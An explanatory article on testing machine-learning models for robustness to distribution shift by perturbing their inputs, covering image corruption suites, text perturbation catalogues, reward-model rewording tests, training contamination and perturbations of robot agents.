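# Measuring robustness to distribution shift by perturbing a trained model's inputs, and the limits of such tests

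## What a test-time perturbation test is

A test-time perturbation test measures how a trained machine-learning model's performance changes when an evaluator alters its inputs in a controlled way. The evaluator keeps the model fixed and compares its score on the altered inputs with its score on the originals. Researchers run such tests on image classifiers, language models and robot controllers, mostly because a model that scores well on clean laboratory data may do much worse with a cheap camera, unusual phrasing or a badly lit kitchen.

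The simplest version of the test uses an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) and 1,000 photographs labeled with their correct classes. The evaluator runs the classifier on the photographs and counts the correct answers, then blurs every photograph by the same amount and repeats the count with the same classifier and labels. The labels still apply because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. If the classifier gets 900 photographs right in the first run and 800 in the second, this amount of blur lowers its accuracy by ten percentage points.

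Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, ran such a test on VGG-16, a popular classifier at the time, using photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 classes. They imitated an out-of-focus lens by averaging each pixel with its neighbours over a disk, and enlarged the disk in steps. The correct class was among VGG-16's five best guesses for 90.88% of sharp images. This fell to 88.06% at a disk radius of 2, 81.48% at 4, 72.69% at 6 and 60.97% at 8, with a larger drop at each step.

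VGG-16 was a frozen model, meaning that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its settings did not change during the test. The blur was a perturbation, a controlled change to the input that should not alter the correct answer. The radius of the disk set the severity of the perturbation. Unperturbed images are called clean images, and the scores on them are called clean scores.

A test-time perturbation test varies only the perturbation and its severity. The model's weights, training data and hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate, made before training) stay fixed, as do the test items and their labels. Cenacchi (2026), in *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction*, adopts this rule to compare classifiers for text, tables and graphs. Perturbations are applied only at evaluation, with settings chosen beforehand and identical for every method. Otherwise an evaluator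 could, even unintentionally, choose the noise level that makes a preferred method look best.

The steps between the image file and the model should also be held fixed. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that VGG-16 scored almost the same on sharp images whether they resized the shorter side to 256 pixels (90.88%) or 512 (90.76%). On images with radius-8 blur, it scored 60.97% at the smaller size and 22.52% at the larger, because enlarging an image also enlarges its blur. Two laboratories using the same model, photographs and blur could therefore report results almost 40 points apart if they resized the images differently.

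### Distribution shift and its three kinds

The blur stands in for distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) calls this dataset shift and defines it as any case where P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y). Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, and P(x, y) is how often the two occur together. P(x, y) equals both P(y|x)P(x) and P(x|y)P(y), and the usual three kinds of shift are distinguished by which of these factors has changed.

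In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of answers for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then do so in cartoons.

Label shift changes how common each class is, P(y), but not what the members of each class look like, P(x|y). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that during a pandemic, a larger share of the patients with a given set of symptoms have the disease.

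Concept shift changes the correct answer for a given input, so P(y|x) differs. The same survey describes a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that might count as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues add a causal condition to these definitions. They use the term covariate shift only for problems where the input determines the answer, as a customer's behaviour determines whether a card payment is fraud, and label shift only for problems where the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Dive into Deep Learning uses the causal direction more loosely, as a guide to which assumption is reasonable.

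Blurring photographs while keeping their labels creates an artificial covariate shift. No single test could cover every kind of shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. No classifier could detect this change from the pictures or prepare for it. A robustness result therefore means little unless the evaluator states which changes it covers.

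### Four other ways to study the problem

An evaluator can test a model under changed conditions by collecting new data from those conditions. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues call a shift natural when the images are unmodified, and synthetic when someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Collected data show how the model does on real inputs of a new kind, which is usually what people care about. Collecting them takes far more work than altering existing images, since people must gather the new images and check every label. The results are also harder to interpret, because lighting, scene composition and type of object may all differ at once, and nobody has a precise description of the difference.

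ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set, shows how much a modest natural shift can matter. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on it. CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures and their accompanying text, loses about 6.

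A middle course is to photograph existing images again from a screen or a print. The optics are then real, and each new picture can still be compared with its original. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, use 54 screen conditions and 162 print conditions. Recapturing images is laborious enough that much of their paper concerns which ones to recapture first.

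Neither a test on collected data nor a perturbation test on a frozen model explains why accuracy drops. VGG-16's 30-point loss under heavy blur might mean that the blur destroyed the evidence in the images, or that the training set contained too few blurred images. Retraining distinguishes between these explanations. Vasiljevic and colleagues trained VGG-16 for three more passes over a mix of sharp and blurred images. Its accuracy at blur radius 8 rose from 60.97% to 87.01%, with almost no loss on sharp images, so the blur had not destroyed the evidence. When they trained on radius-8 blur alone, the model scored 88.43% on that blur but only 16.10% on sharp images.

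Fang and colleagues used retraining to find out why CLIP is more robust to distribution shift than other models. They assembled 463,622 ImageNet pictures with their original captions and trained models on them with and without the captions. The captions made no difference to robustness. Across their experiments, the variety of the training images accounted for nearly all of CLIP's advantage. Finding causes this way requires access to the training data and at least one training run for each suspected cause.

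A model can also adapt while it is in use. For example, traffic camera lenses wear slowly, and *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests a few update steps on recent data in such situations instead of training from scratch. Tests of adaptation measure how well a model recovers after some exposure to the new conditions. They need data from those conditions, and the score depends on how much of it the model has already used. For agents that learn by trial and error, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two kinds of test: evaluating one policy across many conditions, and evaluating a sequence of policies developed along the way.

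One objection to frozen tests is that they don't let the model adapt. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the argument that popular corruption benchmarks underestimate robustness in many applications, because the model starts with no information about the corruption even when the same one occurs repeatedly. The objection is strong for a fixed camera with a dirty lens, where the system has weeks to adjust, but much weaker for a single blurred photograph from a stranger's phone.

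The last alternative is to search for the worst input. An adversarial search looks for the smallest change to an image that makes one particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two ideas side by side. For a classifier f and a set C of ordinary corruptions c, corruption robustness is an average over C:

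E[P(f(c(x)) = y)]

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all changes δ smaller than a budget b:

min P(f(x + δ) = y)

The search has to start over for each model, because a change that fools one classifier may not fool another. It is a security test of whether an attacker could make the model fail with a small change.

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the distance to the nearest failure does not measure how likely a chance disturbance is to cause one. One photograph may have a single failure very close by, in a direction that random noise almost never takes, while another has failures a little further off in every direction. By this measure the first is more fragile, but ordinary noise would make the model fail on the second far more often. A good score on blur also gives no assurance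 against an adversary, because networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes.

### Why evaluators freeze the model

The most obvious reason to perturb inputs at test time is that it takes far less computation than retraining. Each new condition requires only another pass of the test items through the model. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers on 1,000 photographs under 18 synthetic conditions, which comes to 19,000 predictions per classifier, including the run on the clean photographs. In 2020 Taori and colleagues ran 204 pre-trained models through 213 test conditions, making about a billion predictions in total. Retraining all 204 models for each condition would have been infeasible.

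Frozen tests are also easy to repeat. Anyone with the code and the clean images can rebuild the perturbed set and use it to test a model released years later. Repeating a test exactly takes more care because many perturbations are partly random. Wei and colleagues did not keep the seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws) for each image, so another team can follow their procedure but may not get the same pixels.

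The test also pairs every altered item with its original, so the evaluator can compare the model's answers to two versions of the same picture. Wei and colleagues describe an image that the classifier still labels correctly after the perturbation, but with its confidence now below the level at which the system accepts an answer. Accuracy is unchanged, but the system now rejects an answer it previously accepted. Comparing two separate collections of photographs, one sharp and one blurred, could not show this change for any single image.

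Scher and Trügler's version of the test needs no access to a classifier's internals. It also makes no assumption about how the classifier was made, so it works even on a set of hand-written rules. This makes it useful for commercial models, which outsiders can query but cannot retrain. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2017 study that made Google's Cloud Vision service fail by adding speckled noise to the input images.

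### From blurred photographs to robots

Speech recognition, where street noise, background chatter and wind are everyday problems, adopted this kind of testing early. Hendrycks and Dietterich trace test sets of noisy audio back to 2000. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) is an early large study of image classifiers. Dodge and Karam studied faults in capture, transmission and storage because these are common, whereas carefully optimised noise is unlikely to turn up in a real camera. They tested four pre-trained networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, after applying blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression at graded levels. Blur and noise greatly reduced the accuracy of all four networks, but compression hardly mattered until image quality became very low. At one of the stronger noise settings, average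 accuracy fell below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

Early studies used their own distortions and strengths, which made their results hard to compare. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich addressed this with ImageNet-C, a standard suite of 15 corruption types at five severities. They intended it for testing existing networks and discouraged training on the same corruptions.

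Researchers have since applied the before-and-after comparison to many models other than classifiers. Wei and colleagues cite VLM-RobustBench, a 2026 benchmark that counts harmful and helpful changes of answer in vision-language models, which respond to pictures and text together. They also cite tests of reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. These tests check whether a reward model still ranks two answers the same way after the input is transformed.

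Robotics tests hold the goal fixed instead of the label. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) changes the conditions of a task but keeps its objective and success criterion. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 algorithms for training robust policies (a policy is the trained program that chooses an agent's actions) and provides an evaluation with 273 perturbation configurations. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both did markedly worse as the shifts grew stronger.

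Researchers still use blur ten years later. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GR00T N1.5, a released robot policy, on four simulated household tasks, such as washing lettuce and rinsing a sink. Each task had 20 starting situations, and they ran each situation once clean and twelve times perturbed, for a total of 1,040 runs. Each perturbed run changed the lighting, the camera angle, the robot's starting position or the sharpness of the camera images, at one of three severities. The mildest blur lowered the average success rate by about 19 percentage points.

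## Building perturbations for images and text

An evaluator builds a perturbation in five steps: choose a factor that varies in the world, write an operator (a function that alters the input to imitate that variation), set a scale of severities, check that the correct answer stays the same, and keep the operator out of the model's training data. Mistakes in the last two steps are hard to notice because the test still produces a score.

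### Image operators and ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, a 2019 suite of corrupted photographs, shows how the first three steps work. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruptions that are common in photographs and grouped them into four families. Low light causes Gaussian noise, bit errors cause impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour), a fast-moving camera causes motion blur, and ice crystals on a lens cause frost. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of every test photograph. They also made one extra corruption per family so that researchers could tune their methods without using the test corruptions.

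| Family | Corruptions in the test | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Colour saturation |

The Gaussian noise operator fits on one line:

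x′ = clip(x + σz), with z drawn from N(0, 1)

Here x is the brightness of one colour at one pixel, from 0 to 1. For each pixel and colour, the operator draws a separate random number z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies it by σ and adds the result to x. Clipping then replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The severity parameter is σ, so a five-level scale is a list of five σ values. With σ at 0.1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 ends up between 0.4 and 0.6 about two times in three. With σ at 0.3, about one mid-grey value in ten falls outside the range and is clipped to 0 or 1.

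Real faults vary even at a fixed strength, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added randomness to other operators where they could. For example, each foggy image in ImageNet-C has its own random fog pattern.

How the evaluator stores the altered images also matters. ImageNet-C consists of lightly compressed JPEG files, so a photograph with added noise also has slight compression damage. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie instead apply corruptions in the computer's memory and warn that this choice can change the results, especially for corruptions with very fine patterns.

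Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second suite, ImageNet-P, to test smaller changes. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time. The evaluator checks whether the classifier's prediction stays the same from frame to frame. ResNet-18, a common classifier, changed its top prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the sequence slowly rescaled the picture.

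### Using the depth of the scene

ImageNet-C's operators treat a photograph as a flat sheet. Their motion blur smears a nearby chair and a distant wall by the same amount, which a real moving camera would not do. Kar, Yeo and colleagues, in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. Their fog operator follows the standard optical model:

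I(x) = R(x)t(x) + A(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−βd(x))

R(x) is the clean image at pixel x, I(x) is the foggy one, A is the light of the surrounding air, and d(x) is the distance to whatever the pixel shows. The fraction of light that gets through the fog, t(x), shrinks with distance, and the severity parameter β sets the fog's thickness. If β is 0.1 per metre, 82% of the light from a chair 2 metres away gets through, compared with 14% from a wall 20 metres away. Doubling β reduces these to 67% and 2%, so thicker fog hides the background long before the foreground.

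The other operators use depth in a similar way. Kar and colleagues imitate a lens focused on one part of a room by cutting the image into layers by distance, blurring each layer according to how far it is from the point of focus, and recombining the layers. For motion blur, they convert the photograph into a cloud of points in 3D space, move a virtual camera through it, fill the gaps that appear behind objects, and combine the resulting views. With a full 3D model of a room, they can also add lamps, tilt the camera or hide a fridge behind a plant. Earlier tests usually imitated hidden objects by deleting random patches of the image.

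Most image collections have no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with MiDaS, a model that predicts distances from a single photograph. To test these estimates, they corrupted 1,280 images of scanned rooms twice, once with true depth and once with predicted depth, and compared the errors of a model that estimates which way each surface faces. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.90 for images focused on the foreground, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 for images focused on the background. Predicted depth is therefore a usable substitute, though a weaker one for images focused on the background.

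They also compared their focus effects with images from Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for realistic visual effects, and found a correlation of 0.80 between the model's errors on the two. Flat defocus blur matched the After Effects images less well. After Effects images are also synthetic, so the result shows that a simple operator can substitute for a more elaborate one, but not how well either matches a real camera.

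The added realism can change how methods compare. ANT, which trains classifiers on deliberately difficult noise, did better on ImageNet-C than AugMix, which trains them on blends of simple image edits, but the two performed about equally well on the depth-based corruptions.

### Why severity 3 differs between operators

Severity numbers rank the versions of one corruption but are not comparable across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog at severity 3 often hides an object more than a brightness change at severity 3. To adjust for this, they divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older classifier, then average the ratios into a mean corruption error.

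Mintun and colleagues made new corruptions, each with five severities, and tested ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on them. Averaged over the severities, its error rate was 32.4% on images with added sparkles and 84.7% on images overlaid with concentric waves, so a claim that a model is robust "up to severity 3" means little without the name of the corruption.

Evaluators have tried to set severity levels less arbitrarily. Kar and colleagues adjusted each depth-based corruption so that its images were, on average, as similar to the originals as the matching ImageNet-C images. They measured similarity with SSIM, a standard formula that compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. This equalises how much the images change, but not necessarily how hard they are to recognise, since a large change to the sky may make no difference to recognising a dog.

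Calibrating on accuracy avoids that problem. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) sets the severities of six new distortions so that accuracy falls gradually from near-perfect to chance. At the highest severity, either people or one particular classifier can only guess. The scale therefore depends on which people or model were used for calibration, and the levels may be unevenly spaced for a later model with different weaknesses.

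### Checking that the label still applies

Strong corruption can remove the information needed to classify an input correctly. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severity of their corruptions as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". If corruption turns a photograph of a frog into pure noise, a classifier's failure to identify the frog should not count as a lack of robustness.

One can train a model on corrupted images to see whether it can learn to recognise them, as Vasiljevic and colleagues did with blur. Li and colleagues took a large classifier trained on web images and trained it further on over 336,000 distorted ImageNet photographs to sort images into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair.

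| Distortion in LAION-C | What it does to the picture | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another picture of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
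| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images on top | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The gains show that most of the distorted images still hold enough information to identify the category. The evidence is weakest for stickers, where the trained model gets a third of the images wrong. Some stickers may cover the whole object, or the model may have needed more training.

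Li and colleagues acknowledge that this check is limited because the retrained model probably relies on cues that no person would use, so they also tested people. Nineteen students viewed distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 categories, for a total of 11,400 trials. The best model clearly beat the best person on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. On the strongest vertical lines, people did better than every model, so the object was plainly still visible.

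### Text operators

Text is harder to alter without changing its meaning. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence, whereas adding 1% to every pixel value leaves a picture of a dog practically unchanged. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence to Sequence Models* showed that existing methods of altering the source sentence in machine translation do not reliably preserve its meaning, and when the meaning changes, the correct translation does too.

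*perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 text perturbations in 11 families and provides software that applies them one at a time. Tran wanted studies to be comparable. Researchers usually write their own perturbations, so "typos" in one study may be different edits from "typos" in another.

| Family | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | The original text |
| Word level | Words and the spaces between them | "don't" becomes "dont" |
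| Character | Single characters | A Cyrillic "a" replaces the identical-looking Latin one |
| Formatting | Layout | A numbered list becomes a bulleted one |
| Normalization | Conventions of writing | "e.g." becomes "for example" |
| Padding | The start and end of the text | Extra blank lines, spaces or quotation marks |
| Schema | Descriptions of data formats for software | The permitted values appear in a new order |
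| Context | What comes before the text | An opening line that expresses urgency |
| Paraphrasing | Wording and grammar | A casual question becomes a formal one |
| Reasoning | The framing of the task | A double negative replaces a plain statement |
| Adversarial | Hidden content | An instruction in invisible characters |

Small edits to text can affect a language model because software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common chunks of characters, and the model receives only the list of tokens. A typo can split a familiar word into several rarer tokens. An invisible character changes the list even though the text looks the same on the screen.

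Tran altered the questions in a multiple-choice science test but not the answer options. One model correctly chose trees for "Which is a renewable resource?" but chose aluminium when the question contained stretched letters. Over 1,172 questions, realistic typos lowered accuracy by 2.30 percentage points on average, and doubled spaces lowered it by 0.34. Tran picked the individual examples because the answer changed, so the averages better indicate the usual size of the effect.

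Most of the operators are ordinary code and give the same output for the same text, settings and seed. Sixteen, including all the paraphrases, use a language model to rewrite the text, and their output can differ between runs. An evaluator who wants to repeat a paraphrase test exactly has to save the paraphrases. The order of the edits also affects the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", while removing the space first gives "Helloworld".

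Some text operators have an easy measure of severity, such as the number of added quotation marks or the share of misspelled words. Paraphrasing has no obvious measure, so Tran suggests translating the text into another language and back, since a more distant language changes the wording more.

Another option is to sort paraphrases by what they change. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this for models that judge how well a robot has followed an instruction. On one measure of instability, GPT-5.1 scored 0.153 when the rewording replaced individual words, 0.204 when it rearranged the sentence, and 0.300 when it switched between describing the action and describing its goal. A test that only swapped synonyms would have made GPT-5.1 look about twice as stable as a test that only switched between action and goal.

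### Checking that the meaning survives

Tran tested the operators by giving the language model Llama-3.3-70B 313 pairs of original and altered texts and asking whether the texts in each pair meant the same thing. An operator could pass this test by barely changing the text, so Tran also measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, relative to their length. A useful perturbation changes a fair amount of the text and still passes the meaning test.

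The judge approved every pair from the formatting, normalization and padding families, and 74% of the word-level pairs. To check that the judge was not approving everything, Tran included perturbations that deliberately change the content, most of them by adding hidden instructions. The judge approved only 15% of these. The catalogue marks operators that change the content as out of scope, and a robustness test should leave them out.

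The operators meant to preserve meaning had an average approval rate of 67%. Tran attributes the low scores partly to opening lines about urgency, which arguably do change the message, and to the schema operators, which suited very few of the test texts. Tran also argues that a human reader would still recover the meaning after character edits. This is plausible for words with added accents, but the check cannot confirm it because the judge is also a language model, and unusual characters may cause it to make errors, as they do for the model under test.

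The judge also made at least one doubtful decision in the other direction. In one of the paper's examples, the judge labeled a perturbed question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to the original, "What is the capital of France".

The check exposed two software defects, which Tran fixed but does not describe. The evaluation used only six source texts, so its percentages are more useful for testing the method than for rating each operator. Evaluators who borrow an operator from the catalogue should check its output on their own test texts.

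### Rewriting the inputs of reward models

Deciding whether a perturbation should change the output is harder for reward models, because the score they give an answer has no fixed correct value. Putting ten quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but makes it look worse, so a slightly lower score might be fair.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, avoid this difficulty by testing rankings. They start from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt x comes with a better answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂. They alter the prompt, the answers or both, usually treating the two answers alike, and require the reward model r to keep its preference:

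r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) exactly when r(x′, y₁′) > r(x′, y₂′)

The primes mark the altered versions. Putting both answers in quotation marks may lower both scores, but it is no reason to prefer the other answer.

The suite has 28 transformations of three kinds. The first kind uses fixed templates, such as spaces around punctuation. The second imitates everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and text that a computer has converted to speech and back. The third targets particular subjects. For example, one transformation for computer code shortens variable names without changing the program's behaviour.

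Some of the noisy rewrites could change the meaning of the text. For back-translation, transcription and the deletion of a random word, Wu and colleagues measured the similarity between the old and new text with a model that represents sentences as lists of numbers. If the similarity was below 0.7, they generated a new version. This removes garbled sentences but cannot guarantee that the meaning stays the same, because a sentence that has lost its "not" can still closely resemble the original. They say they have no strict guarantee for the machine-written rewrites, and they checked a small number by hand.

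They tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell for both small and large models, often to below the 50% expected from guessing. The model that ranked first among seven of them lost that position under 18 of the 28 transformations. An evaluator choosing a reward model by its clean score could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

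Wu and colleagues got their clearest result on RewardBench's mathematics problems, where the better solution always gives its final answer in a box and the worse one always gives it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The reward models had apparently learned to favour the box, so part of their high score on the original problems came from the formatting.

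Other transformations are deliberately unfair. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one. The comments don't change what the programs do, but few users would write them. Results on this transformation are better evidence of robustness to manipulation than to everyday noise, and an average over all 28 transformations mixes the two.

### How training exposure spoils the test

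A model trained on blurred images will do well on them. Its score shows that the training worked, but is little evidence of how the model will handle a fault that nobody anticipated. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask anyone who trains on ImageNet-C's corruptions to say so clearly.

Wu and colleagues had to deal with this when they tried to make reward models more robust. They trained a model on answers y with scores s, along with a paraphrase ỹ of each answer, and minimised

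(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term rewards accurate scores. The second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase, and α sets the weight of this penalty. Because the model had been trained on paraphrases, Wu and colleagues reported the other transformations separately. On ordinary conversations, the average loss of accuracy from these other transformations, which the model had not been trained on, fell from 15.9 to 8.3 percentage points. However, accuracy on the unaltered conversations also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%.

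Leaving the exact test operators out of training may not be enough to make the test corruptions new to a model. In 2021, Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on small images that they had shifted, sheared or rotated, and then tested them on motion blur. None had seen blur in training, but they did much better on it than a classifier trained on clean images. The training method overlaid several shifted copies of each image, which looks much like blur.

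Mintun and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement. They describe each image edit by the average change it causes in the internal features of a trained classifier, written f. The distance from a training method to a corruption c is then

min‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖

where the minimum runs over many edits a that the training method can produce, and E averages over random versions of the corruption. The distance is small if even one training edit resembles the corruption. They tried 512 combinations of nine simple edits. For 12 of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types, applied to small images, the rank correlation between this distance and the classifier's error was above 0.6. Training methods closer to the test tended to score better on it.

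They then built a new test from the ten corruption types, out of 30 candidates, that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a normally trained ResNet-50 made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. A training method that gave general robustness should have kept its advantage on the new test.

| Training method | What it adds to training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on the new corruptions (%) | Advantage over normal training (points) |
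|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | Standard edits only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | A learned selection of edits | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1, then 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Photographs repainted in other styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7, then 1.9 |
| AugMix | Blends of simple edits | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | Square patches of noise | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8, then 1.1 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage on the new corruptions. ImageNet-C contains several kinds of noise, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to training images. Greater difficulty alone does not explain this loss, because Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on edited training images, and these did about as well on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C, or slightly better.

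The result also casts doubt on using the four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C as an independent test. Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15. Speckle noise, for example, closely resembles Gaussian noise. Researchers still use them this way. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) transfer robustness from one classifier to another. They train the first on the 15 main corruptions and the second only on clean images, then score the second on the four extra corruptions. Its accuracy improves by 4.5 points on average in one comparison. This is good evidence that robustness to familiar kinds of damage can pass between models, but transfer to quite different kinds remains untested.

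### ImageNet-C and models trained on the web

The rule against training on test corruptions depends on researchers knowing what is in the training data. ImageNet was curated, so an evaluator could reasonably treat heavy blur or noise as new to a model trained on it. Recent models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, gathered from the web with little filtering. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of this kind, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression damage as ImageNet-C. They conclude that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for such models.

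In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and gradually reduced the share of noise. Error on noisy test images stayed low until the share was almost zero, which suggests that even a small number of noisy training images could matter.

Li and colleagues also found that average accuracy on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C stays near or above 60% even at high severities, and that the models score similarly. On LAION-C, the scores are lower and more spread out. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a neural network's features, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

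The distance is more direct evidence of familiarity than the accuracy figures are. A familiar test can still be hard, and a model might score well on ImageNet-C because it has become more robust. Measuring how much exposure contributes would require training the same model with and without the damaged pictures, which is expensive at this scale.

Whether a model has already seen a test's corruptions depends on its training data as well as on the test. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still uses CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, to test robustness to distribution shift. These corruptions are as new to a classifier trained only on clean CIFAR-10 pictures as they were in 2019. But an outsider cannot know whether a commercial model with undisclosed training data has seen them.

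Li and colleagues wanted distortions that web data would not contain, so they had to make them very artificial. One distortion, for example, turns a picture of a dog into a mosaic of other photographs, which no camera fault would do. Kar and colleagues instead made their corruptions as realistic as they could, but web pictures are most likely to contain corruptions of that kind. An evaluator needs realistic fog to predict performance in fog, even if the model has seen fog before, but testing how a model copes with the unexpected requires strange distortions that are kept out of later training sets. Li and colleagues therefore ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

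## Perturbing robots and other agents that act over time

An agent such as a robot arm changes what it observes next by acting, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on the next. A perturbation can therefore lead to further changes in the agent's inputs. Suppose an evaluator turns the camera slightly, so that a mug appears 2 centimetres to the left of where it stands. The gripper closes on the rim instead of the handle and knocks the mug over. The evaluator changed only the camera angle, but the next image also shows a mug on its side, which the policy may never have seen in training.

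The loop also gives the agent chances to recover. If the gripper starts to drift while it is still some way from its target, the next few images may show the error in time for the policy to correct it. The evaluator can't tell from a single altered image whether an error will grow or die out, so they have to run the whole episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish) and score the outcome. The clean and perturbed runs show different scenes after the first differing action, so their images can no longer be compared in pairs, as sharp and blurred versions of a photograph can.

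Perturbing an agent also requires deciding how often the perturbation changes. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues specify this for each random value, along with its size. Noise that changes at every step tends to push the arm in different directions and partly cancel out, while a sensor error drawn once and held for the whole episode pushes every action the same way. Two tests with errors of the same size can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

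### Five places where a change can enter

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo and colleagues break one turn of the loop into five parts:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s, o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, o is what the agent observes, a is the action it chooses, s′ is the next state, and r is the reward, a number that scores the step. A different mechanism produces each factor, and a distribution shift is a change in at least one mechanism.

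The formula makes a simplifying assumption, the Markov property, that once the state and action are known, the observation has no effect on what happens next. A dirty lens, for example, can affect a mug's position only by changing the robot's action. The factor p(s) differs from the others because the evaluator sets the state only at the start of an episode, and each later s is the s′ of the previous step. The evaluator therefore changes the starting position once per episode, while a turned camera affects every step.

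For an arm that has to put a mug on a shelf, the five places look like this:

| Where the change enters | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | p(s) at the first step | The mug stands 10 cm further from the arm |
| Observation | p(o\|s) | A turned camera shows the mug in the wrong place |
| Choice of action | p(a\|s, o) | A cheaper chip rounds the policy's output, so the same image leads to a slightly different command |
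| Dynamics | p(s′\|s, a) | A worn motor moves the arm less far for the same command |
| Reward | p(r\|s, a, s′) | The scoring program gives a point for touching the shelf, with or without the mug |

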